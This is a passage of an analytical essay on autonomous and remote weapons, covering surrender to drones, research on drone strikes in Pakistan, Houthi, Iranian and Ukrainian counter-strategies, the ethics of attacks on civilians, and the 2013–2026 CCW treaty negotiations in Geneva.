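Even if a machine recognises that a soldier is surrendering, there may be nobody nearby to take him prisoner. A flying drone cannot search him for weapons or tie his hands. It can lead him to someone who can, but a five-kilometre walk at four kilometres an hour takes 75 minutes. A small quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour would need two others to take over from it in turn. Other drones from either side may attack him on the way, unless the drone's crew can warn their own side and his former comrades fail to notice.

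He must also keep obeying his captors, because trying to escape would make him a target again. A man who leaves the route may be running away or avoiding a mine, and the operator may not be able to hear him explain. A ground robot could make this easier by carrying a two-way radio, collecting his rifle and moving beside him. The robots that evacuate wounded soldiers could perhaps carry prisoners too.

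Captors who cannot take a prisoner to safety must release him. Jasutis and colleagues apply this rule to a platoon that is under attack and needs its four guards back in the trench. The guards must leave their 60 prisoners unharmed, even if the prisoners may rejoin the enemy. The operator of a drone whose battery is running out is in much the same position, and may not kill a man merely because there is no way to bring him in.

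Sparrow argues that if no captor arrives within a reasonable time, soldiers who surrendered to a machine may lawfully take up arms again. Their enemies might then suspect that every later surrender to a drone is a trick to make the drone leave. Sending a ground robot to collect the soldiers' weapons would reduce that suspicion.

An army could try to avoid these difficulties by ruling that nobody can surrender unless a captor is present, much as the American lawyer did in 2007. Its machines would then not need to recognise surrender. But a soldier facing only machines could not save his life by surrendering, and Sparrow thinks this would arguably make autonomous weapons unethical in many roles armies want them for.

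## How weaker opponents respond, 2001 to 2026

A soldier who can't surrender to the machines attacking him has a strong reason to keep fighting, but he may have no enemy within reach. The United States put militants in Pakistan in this position from 2004, when the CIA began killing them with drones piloted from thousands of kilometres away. Paul Kahn had predicted that people who cannot reach their enemy's soldiers will attack civilians instead, but they also have other options.

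### What a side can do when it can't hit back

A weaker opponent can give in, as Slobodan Milošević did over Kosovo. He remained president for another year, so he had something to gain by settling. A militant named on a drone target list has less reason to negotiate, because his opponents usually offer him no terms.

A weaker opponent can hide. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) recount in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, advised his followers to move to Kunar, an Afghan province whose mountains and trees would protect them from aircraft. Cities also offer cover, because an attacker who wants to spare civilians will hesitate to bomb a crowded street. The law of war forbids fighters to use civilians as shields, but civilians keep their legal protection even when fighters break this rule.

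Some militants attack the stronger side's civilians. In May 2010, Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in New York's Times Square, but it failed to explode. He said he was responding to drone strikes in Pakistan.

Others attack the people and places that the machines depend on. In December 2009 a Jordanian doctor whom the CIA trusted as an informant blew himself up at its base in Khost, Afghanistan, which helped find drone targets. He killed seven CIA officers and contractors. In a video he had promised revenge for Baitullah Mehsud, a Pakistani Taliban leader killed by a drone strike that August. He could not reach the drone pilots, so he attacked people who gathered their intelligence. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked the factory in Tatarstan where Russia builds long-range drones.

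The weaker side can also get its own drones. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from consumer quadcopters.

### Did drone strikes reduce terrorism in Pakistan?

Johnston and Sarbahi counted weekly drone strikes and terrorist attacks in the seven districts of Pakistan's tribal areas from January 2007 to September 2011. They argue that the exact week of a strike was largely a matter of chance, since clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's work schedule could delay it. The districts averaged 0.88 terrorist attacks a week overall, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Terrorist attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks.

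They found no sign that militants moved their attacks to neighbouring areas. But they couldn't show that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike, so militants may only have waited for the drones to leave.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole programme rather than individual strikes by comparing parts of the tribal areas where American drones could fly with parts where they could not. In the year before the programme, the affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties (killed or wounded) a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme prevented 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month.

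The strikes did too little damage to explain a fall that large. Mir and Moore think militants' fear of drones mattered more, because it made them travel less, avoid their phones and distrust each other. Hiding kept some of them alive, but it also made them worse at fighting.

Research on the rest of Pakistan is much less favourable. Saeed and Spagat (2025), in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, used the weather to test whether drone strikes cause suicide bombings. Drones need fairly clear skies and suicide bombers do not, so if suicide bombings across the country rise after clear weather over North Waziristan, where most strikes took place, the strikes are a likely cause. Saeed and Spagat estimate that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing within a month, and that such reprisals made up 18 to 26 percent of all suicide bombings from July 2008 to 2016.

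Those two figures can't both hold for every strike. Saeed and Spagat list 353 strikes under President Obama, which would have caused at least 353 bombings. If those were at most 26 percent of the total, Pakistan would have had more than 1,350 suicide bombings, but counts based on news reports put the number at a few hundred. The method measures the effect of strikes whose timing depended on the weather, and those strikes may have been unusual. The direction of the result is therefore safer to rely on than its size.

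Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, used wind in a similar way. They estimate that the strikes caused 16 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 and 2,964 deaths, about seven per strike. Both studies' estimates could be biased if Pakistan also launched more air strikes on clear, calm days and those strikes provoked militants, though Mahmood and Jetter try to account for Pakistan's own operations.

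*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) compares strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that aimed at one and missed. Chance largely decides whether a missile hits, so the groups should otherwise have been similar. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the next six months, at 48 to 70 percent. Rigterink's explanation is that new leaders have less control over members who are more eager for violence than the leaders are.

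### Why the studies disagree

Researchers studied different places and periods. If a series of strikes prevents ten attacks in Waziristan but provokes five in Lahore and Karachi, a study of Waziristan will correctly find a decrease and a study of the two cities will correctly find an increase. Rigterink makes this point about the studies by Johnston and Sarbahi and by Mir and Moore, whose methods cannot measure violence outside the tribal areas.

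The researchers also disagree about whether strikes cause violence to fall. Johnston and Sarbahi treat the timing of strikes as nearly random. Mahmood and Jetter object that militants who are moving camp are both easier to hit and less able to attack, so violence would fall after a strike even if the strike had no effect.

The studies also conflict over whom the militants attacked. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) found that strikes pushed militants into cities, where they faced more police and soldiers on unfamiliar ground and attacked civilians more often. This fits Kahn's prediction. Saeed and Spagat found that the reprisals mainly hit Pakistani security forces, though they killed many civilians too. In both accounts, any retaliation harmed mostly Pakistanis, while the drones kept American pilots safe.

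A wider comparison is more favourable to drones. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) covers all 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2001 and 2019. Schwartz and Fuhrmann's summary of the results, *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* (2022), reports about six fewer terrorist attacks (35 percent) and 31 fewer deaths from terrorism (75 percent) a year in a country that gets them. They are more confident that terrorism declines than about the size of the decline, which varies with the statistical model.

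Schwartz and his co-authors measured terrorism in the countries that owned the drones. A bombing in Karachi that followed an American strike would not count as terrorism in the United States, so drones could protect their owners and still make other countries more dangerous. Governments may also buy drones when terrorism is at its worst and likely to fall anyway. Pakistan began using its own armed drones in 2015, a year after its army launched a large ground offensive against militants. The study controls for civil wars and other influences, but this sort of coincidence is hard to rule out.

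### The Houthis and merchant ships

No state was willing to give the militants in Pakistan long-range weapons, but Iran was willing to supply them to the Houthis, an armed movement that controls the Yemeni capital and much of the north. *How Iranian tech empowers Houthi drone, missile attacks in the Red Sea* (Demarest, 2024) quotes an analyst who said that the Houthis had some of the most sophisticated copies or variants of Iranian weapons.

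The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. By the summer of 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships, sunk four and killed at least eight sailors. They also fired repeatedly at American warships but did not hit one. Kahn's prediction fits these results well, because the navies stayed safe while civilian sailors died. It explains the Houthis' motives less well, because they chose merchant ships from the start to put pressure on Israel and its allies.

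Western navies shot down cheap drones with expensive missiles. In *French Navy defends use of million-euro missiles to down Houthi drones*, Ruitenberg (2024) reports that a French admiral answered critics by saying a cheap drone can still do major damage to a cargo ship. He was right to compare the price of the missile with the possible damage to the ship. If a drone has a 5 percent chance of doing €100 million of damage, a missile that stops it saves €5 million on average. But a frigate carries a limited number of missiles and generally has to return to port for more.

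From March to May 2025 the United States bombed more than 1,000 targets in Yemen, at a cost of over a billion dollars. The Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones, worth about $30 million each, in under six weeks. President Trump then stopped the bombing in return for a promise to leave American ships alone. In July the Houthis sank two ships from other countries. The Houthis had made fighting them expensive enough for the United States to settle for protecting its own ships, though they had not beaten the US Navy.

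The respite for other countries' ships did not last either. On 20 July 2026 the Houthis declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia. An attack in August killed four crew members of a merchant ship, three Pakistanis and an Indonesian, according to Yemeni authorities cited in Global Market News' *Houthi Attack Kills Six as U.S. Strikes Ship* (2026). A second strike killed two members of a pro-government force who had come to rescue the crew. By September the Houthis were better placed than ever to control the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Altman's *The Outlook Is Getting Grimmer By The Day For Oil Exports* (2026).

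### Iran's missiles and the shortage of interceptors

Iran could do little to stop the aircraft that bombed it in 2026. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that American forces attacked over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 300 to 500 a day later on. Iran fired drones and ballistic missiles at American bases, Gulf states and energy facilities. Its launches fell sharply after four days but continued to do damage.

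Gulf states said in June that they had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). Some states had reported stopping 80 to 90 percent in the first weeks. If that rate held throughout, about 780 to 1,750 got through.

A Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Broad Horizon puts an Iranian attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so shooting one down with a Patriot costs about 80 to 200 times as much as the drone. The difference is much smaller for ballistic missiles, which cost $1 million to $3 million each.

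Supply became a more serious problem than price. By late July the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to a CSIS estimate in Army Times (2026). Interceptors used to defend American bases in the Gulf were not available to Ukraine. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) explains that Ukraine was urgently seeking the same missiles to protect itself from nightly Russian attacks.

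According to an American official cited in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), the military responded by letting some missiles through, but only when it judged that they would not endanger American lives. This is a clear example of force protection, since the military accepts damage to its buildings and equipment and saves its scarcest weapons for protecting its soldiers. The official mentioned only American lives, so it is unclear how much the safety of local civilians counted.

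The defences did not protect every soldier. Iran attacked at least nine American outposts in under three weeks that July and killed three soldiers in Jordan. The United States then bombed Iranian forces to "punish" them, as its regional command put it (Al-Monitor, *US launches strikes to 'punish' Iran after troops killed*, 2026).

Iran still could not stop the bombing, and the aircrews over the country remained fairly safe. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* concludes that Iran's attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing American operations.

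### The raid on Russia's bombers

Russian bomber crews had been safer still, because they launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from deep inside Russian airspace, where Ukraine could not shoot down their planes. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked the bombers on the ground.

Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. Drivers who apparently did not know what they were carrying parked the lorries near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs opened, and operators controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. The security service said that software took over when a drone lost its connection.

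Ukraine claimed that its drones hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even the smaller losses would be serious, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

Ukraine could not reach the enemy force in the air, but it found a way to hit back without attacking civilians, since military aircraft on a military airfield are lawful targets. Its use of ordinary-looking lorries is more debatable. The law forbids soldiers to pose as civilians in order to kill, wound or capture an enemy. A raid on parked aircraft comes close to breaking this rule but does not clearly do so. The raid did put the lorry drivers in danger.

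### Whether one-sided safety lasts

The three cases have very different costs:

| Case | Weaker side's weapons | Stronger side's expense or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Houthis, 2023–2025 | Drones and missiles of Iranian design | About €1 million per French missile; over $1 billion for the American bombing |
| Iran, 2026 | $20,000–50,000 per drone; $1–3 million per ballistic missile | $3.9 million per Patriot; $26 billion of munitions in 16 days |
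| Ukraine's raid, 2025 | 117 drones, probably under $250,000 in total | About ten aircraft destroyed (American estimate); $7 billion (Ukraine's claim) |

The $26 billion is a RUSI estimate reported in Annahar's *Iran War Exposes Costly 'Reload Gap'* (2026). It covers the United States, Israel and their allies, and includes the weapons they used to attack Iran. The table also leaves out the damage the weaker sides suffered. Iran and the Houthis spent little to impose high costs, but bombing destroyed far more in their countries than they destroyed elsewhere.

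Richer armies can buy cheap weapons too. Broad Horizon reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $2,500 destroyed over 70 percent of the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Ukraine brought down, and that they were already protecting American troops in Jordan. At those prices the defender spends less than the attacker. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that the United States has also copied the Shahed for its own use.

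A rich state still has an advantage over opponents with cheap drones. It can probably fight an isolated armed group with little risk to its own soldiers. Against a state, or a group that a state supplies, it can keep its pilots and operators fairly safe, but not everyone who supports them. Distance also gives less protection than it used to, because a lorry can carry drones across a continent. Autonomous weapons could make raids launched from lorries easier because they would not need a phone network to link them to their operators.

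### Does weakness excuse attacks on civilians?

In *The Ethics of Insurgency* (2015), the Israeli political scientist Michael Gross is unusually sympathetic to fighters who have a just cause but cannot reach any lawful target. He argues that guerrillas with a just cause, such as ending a foreign occupation, are entitled to a fighting chance. If the rules allowed everything a modern air force does and forbade everything its opponents could do, they would guarantee victory for the stronger side.

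Gross therefore asks which methods the rules could permit while still protecting civilians. He would let guerrillas attack some civilians who contribute to the enemy's war effort, though usually with less than lethal force, and he defends limited use of human shields. He does not defend killing civilians who play no part in the war. His argument might justify a cyberattack on a company that supplies the occupying army, but not the killing of an Indonesian sailor on a merchant ship.

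The standard reply is that civilians keep their immunity however unequal the two sides are. A civilian sailor who threatens nobody doesn't become a legitimate target because a Houthi commander has failed to hit a destroyer. If weakness justified attacking civilians, the groups with the fewest fighters and the least support would be allowed to kill the most freely. Similarly, someone who can't reach his attacker may not shoot the attacker's child, even if that is the only way to save himself.

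Michael Walzer allowed one exception to the rule against attacking civilians. In a "supreme emergency", when a political community faces imminent destruction, he thought its leaders might have to attack them, as Britain did when it bombed German cities early in the Second World War. The exception depends on the scale of the disaster, so it would not cover a group that is merely losing.

The laws of war already make some allowance for weaker forces. Guerrillas who wore uniforms all the time would rarely survive, so the First Additional Protocol lets some of them keep their status as combatants if they carry their weapons openly during an attack and while they move into position for it. The United States rejected this rule, which it thought would endanger civilians because they are harder to tell apart from fighters without uniforms.

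Gross's argument is more persuasive as a reason to give weaker sides better lawful options than to excuse unlawful ones. In an armed conflict, an air force pilot who flies drones from a base in Nevada is a lawful target at that base. But the law gives a state's soldiers a right to fight that members of most armed groups don't have, so a militant who attacked the base could be charged with murder, just as he could for attacking a supermarket. States could give such fighters a reason to choose the base by offering a postwar amnesty to those who attacked only military targets. The Second Additional Protocol, which covers civil wars, already encourages broad amnesties once the fighting ends.

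## The decision on a treaty, 2013 to November 2026

Amnesties might steer the weaker side towards military targets, but the side with autonomous weapons needs separate rules. Campaigners have been asking for a treaty on these weapons since 2012. They have talked mostly about civilians, although one of the main proposals would also protect enemy soldiers. States that resist a treaty talk partly about their own soldiers.

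### From a call for a ban to a draft text

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. It accepted that such weapons would keep some soldiers out of danger, but warned that leaders might then go to war more readily and that civilians would bear more of the harm. Two days later the US Defense Department issued its first directive on autonomous weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but didn't ban the weapons.

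Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, as Magnus Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a new treaty. The convention has 128 members, and any of them can block a decision.

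One of the five protocols, a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, exists mainly to protect soldiers. An army may still shoot an enemy gunner but may not use a laser designed to blind him. So there is a precedent for a CCW rule that protects enemy soldiers from one kind of attack but not others.

Expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In 2023 states told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts therefore spent three years drafting a text without knowing whether it would become law. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then 76 states were ready to negotiate on the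 basis of the experts' work. Seventy of them were CCW members, 55 percent of the total, which would be enough if the CCW decided by majority.

The UN General Assembly does decide by vote, though its resolutions on weapons don't bind anyone. Its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
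|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly requested that the Secretary-General collect states' views, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against it, and the United States voted for it. The second led to talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 text lists "lowering the threshold for" conflicts among the dangers, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full General Assembly adopted that text by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN record for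 *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it wants limits on what they may attack, for how long and over how large an area. It also wants these weapons kept away from civilians and supervised by a human who can switch them off.

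The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover soldiers too, but it would protect them only from machines whose sensors search for people. A Russian infantryman walking towards a Ukrainian trench would remain a lawful target for a rifleman, a mortar crew or a drone pilot. He would be protected only from a machine that searched the field for human shapes and attacked him without anyone having chosen him. The ban would not protect a soldier in a tank from a machine that searched for tanks, even if the attack killed him.

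A ban that protected only civilians would be much weaker. It would require the machine to tell soldiers from civilians, which the law already requires of any attacker, and armies could claim that better software had solved the problem. The ICRC wants a ban to protect soldiers too, partly because a machine may fail to notice that a soldier has surrendered. It also has a moral objection that applies however well the machine works. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving such decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

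### Whether a machine's choice violates dignity

Robert Sparrow defends a version of this moral reason in *Robots and Respect* (2016), though he thinks the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than most critics admit. He accepts that a machine might attack lawfully in places with few civilians, such as under the sea. But he draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that people who fight each other still have a relationship as people. A soldier who shoots an enemy should be responding to what that enemy is doing and be able, at least in principle, to justify the shot to him. A machine has no attitude towards the man it kills, so Sparrow thinks letting it choose its victims comes close to treating them as vermin.

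It is not obvious why the relationship must exist at the moment of the attack. The commander who launches the machine is a person, and he can give the enemy the same justification a rifleman could. Like him, the crew that fires a cruise missile doesn't know who is asleep in the barracks. Sparrow takes this difficulty seriously and relies partly on convention. He argues that whether an act is disrespectful depends on what people understand it to mean, as with the treatment of corpses, and many people are horrified by the idea of a machine deciding to kill. But conventions change, and this one seems less settled than it would have to be for Sparrow's argument to work. The American survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found little evidence that concern for dignity explains why people dislike these weapons.

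In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare these weapons with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research suggest that people in combat are rarely like this. If respect requires considering a person's humanity before killing them, much ordinary killing in war is disrespectful too, such as when an exhausted soldier fires at a movement in the trees.

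Heller is right that human control doesn't guarantee respect, but it does make mercy possible, as it did for the Russian soldier near Bakhmut who pleaded with a drone crew.

Suppose piloted drones would kill 100 of the 1,000 conscripts defending a position, and autonomous drones could take it while killing only 80. I expect most of the conscripts would prefer the autonomous drones, however undignified the deaths. If so, dignity cannot justify a ban that leads to the deaths of many of the soldiers it is meant to respect.

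However, armies short of pilots want autonomy largely to attack more often. If the autonomous drones would kill 200 of the 1,000, the conscripts have an obvious reason to want a ban, even without a theory of dignity. The soldier's case for the Red Cross proposal therefore depends mostly on how many people the weapons would kill and whether he could surrender to them.

### The case against binding rules

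The United States made the opposite case in a 2018 paper for the CCW, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that autonomy could help soldiers comply with the law by making attacks more accurate and giving commanders a better picture of where civilians are. It also argued that machines could reduce the need for soldiers to open fire at once in self-defence. Some states at the 2026 conference argued that existing law was sufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

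The argument about soldiers' safety applies mainly to remote control, which no major proposal would ban. But the war in Ukraine has strengthened it, because drone crews there work inside the kill zone and the enemy hunts them. If one crew could launch enough autonomous drones to do the work of five, four crews could leave. A ban would keep some of those people in danger. The Red Cross proposal would keep fewer of them there, because it would let software attack certain vehicles and shoot down drones, but the crews that attack infantry would have to stay.

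Governments also fear that their rivals would cheat. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update may allow a drone that needed a pilot to select its own targets. The drone's wreckage might not show whether a human had marked the target. An army that obeyed the treaty could then lose soldiers to an enemy that violated it.

Ukraine has already faced a similar decision over anti-personnel mines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon. It joined the 1997 treaty banning them, but Russia did not, and used them in its invasion. In 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also withdrew that year because they feared a Russian attack. Governments that had accepted the ban in peacetime decided that too many of their soldiers might die in a war if they kept to it.

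One old solution is to make the promise conditional. Many states joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons but declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used such weapons first. A similar declaration would let a government accept the Red Cross proposal without leaving its soldiers at a lasting disadvantage. This would work less well for software than for chemical weapons, because each side could accuse the other of breaking the rule and neither could easily prove the violation.

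American policy gives the military wide discretion over autonomous weapons. The 2012 directive, which the Defense Department revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. It neither requires a human to approve each target nor bans weapons aimed at people. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

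The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. It labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and an appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

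### Five days in Geneva

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

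Roughly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). American delegates proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Diplomats quoted in the *Guardian* said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia was deliberately wasting time.

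Other governments took positions in between. Stanciuc cites EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. According to Bot Mutiny, Ukraine, China and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. Ukraine risked little by taking this position because Russia was certain to block the protocol.

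Løvold follows the text hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
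| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared the conference would end without an agreement. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be binding or voluntary. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

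Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reprints in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

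States have moved from drafting "elements of an instrument", as the 2023 mandate put it, to drafting the instrument itself, which is little progress for three years' work. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, which seems truer of Russia. The United States had asked for five years and guidelines, but got two years, with the form of the outcome left open. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows but states could regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). If the talks do this, states will have to say whether a machine may hunt individual soldiers.

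Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, so Russia could allow one to be adopted in 2028 and then not join.

### What the proposals would change in Ukraine

In a war where humans still choose nearly all the targets, none of these proposals would stop most of the killing:

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | Human must order each attack | Optional guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
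| Pilot steers a drone into a soldier | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pilot marks a soldier, software steers the last stretch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone finds and attacks tanks by itself | Allowed, within limits | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Drone finds and attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

According to Ziegler, nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate the ban in the third column, which would cover weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Guidelines could recommend similar limits, but an army could ignore them.

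Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 drone casualties in 2026 up to 25 October. If no more than 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, and they hit people about as often as the others, even the strictest ban would have affected at most about 3,000 of those casualties. Piloted drones would have hit many of the same men. A ban would also not have saved most of the civilians whom drones have killed. NPR reports that the UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, which humans still control.

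A ban would matter much more if autonomous weapons became common. Ukraine most wants to attack Russian assault troops, who now mostly come on foot or by motorcycle. The Red Cross proposal would prohibit autonomous drones from searching for men on foot. It would probably also prohibit them from searching for motorcycles, because it would limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and civilians ride motorcycles too. Ukraine would therefore still need a pilot for nearly every attack on infantry.

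A ban would hurt Ukraine if only Ukraine obeyed it, but could save soldiers on both sides if both obeyed. Suppose piloted drones hit 100 infantrymen in each army every day, and autonomous ones would double that. If both armies adopt autonomous drones, each loses 200 men a day. Each army still has a reason to adopt them, because hitting more of the enemy is useful whether or not the enemy adopts them too. Ukraine has fewer men to lose, so it may have more to gain from a ban that Russia obeyed. Ukraine's willingness to discuss a protocol therefore makes sense, and so would a refusal to give up the weapons alone.

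Campaigners who have given up on the CCW want to write a treaty elsewhere, without the states that block one. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Governments negotiated the 2008 convention against cluster munitions in a similar way, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the current war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

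A treaty on autonomous weapons could have an even less balanced effect. Russia would stay out and could carry on as before. European governments that joined might have to stop supplying Ukraine with drones that autonomously find soldiers, because treaties of this kind usually forbid members from helping others use the banned weapon. Unless the treaty made an exception for countries under attack, it would then protect Russian infantry better than Ukrainian infantry.
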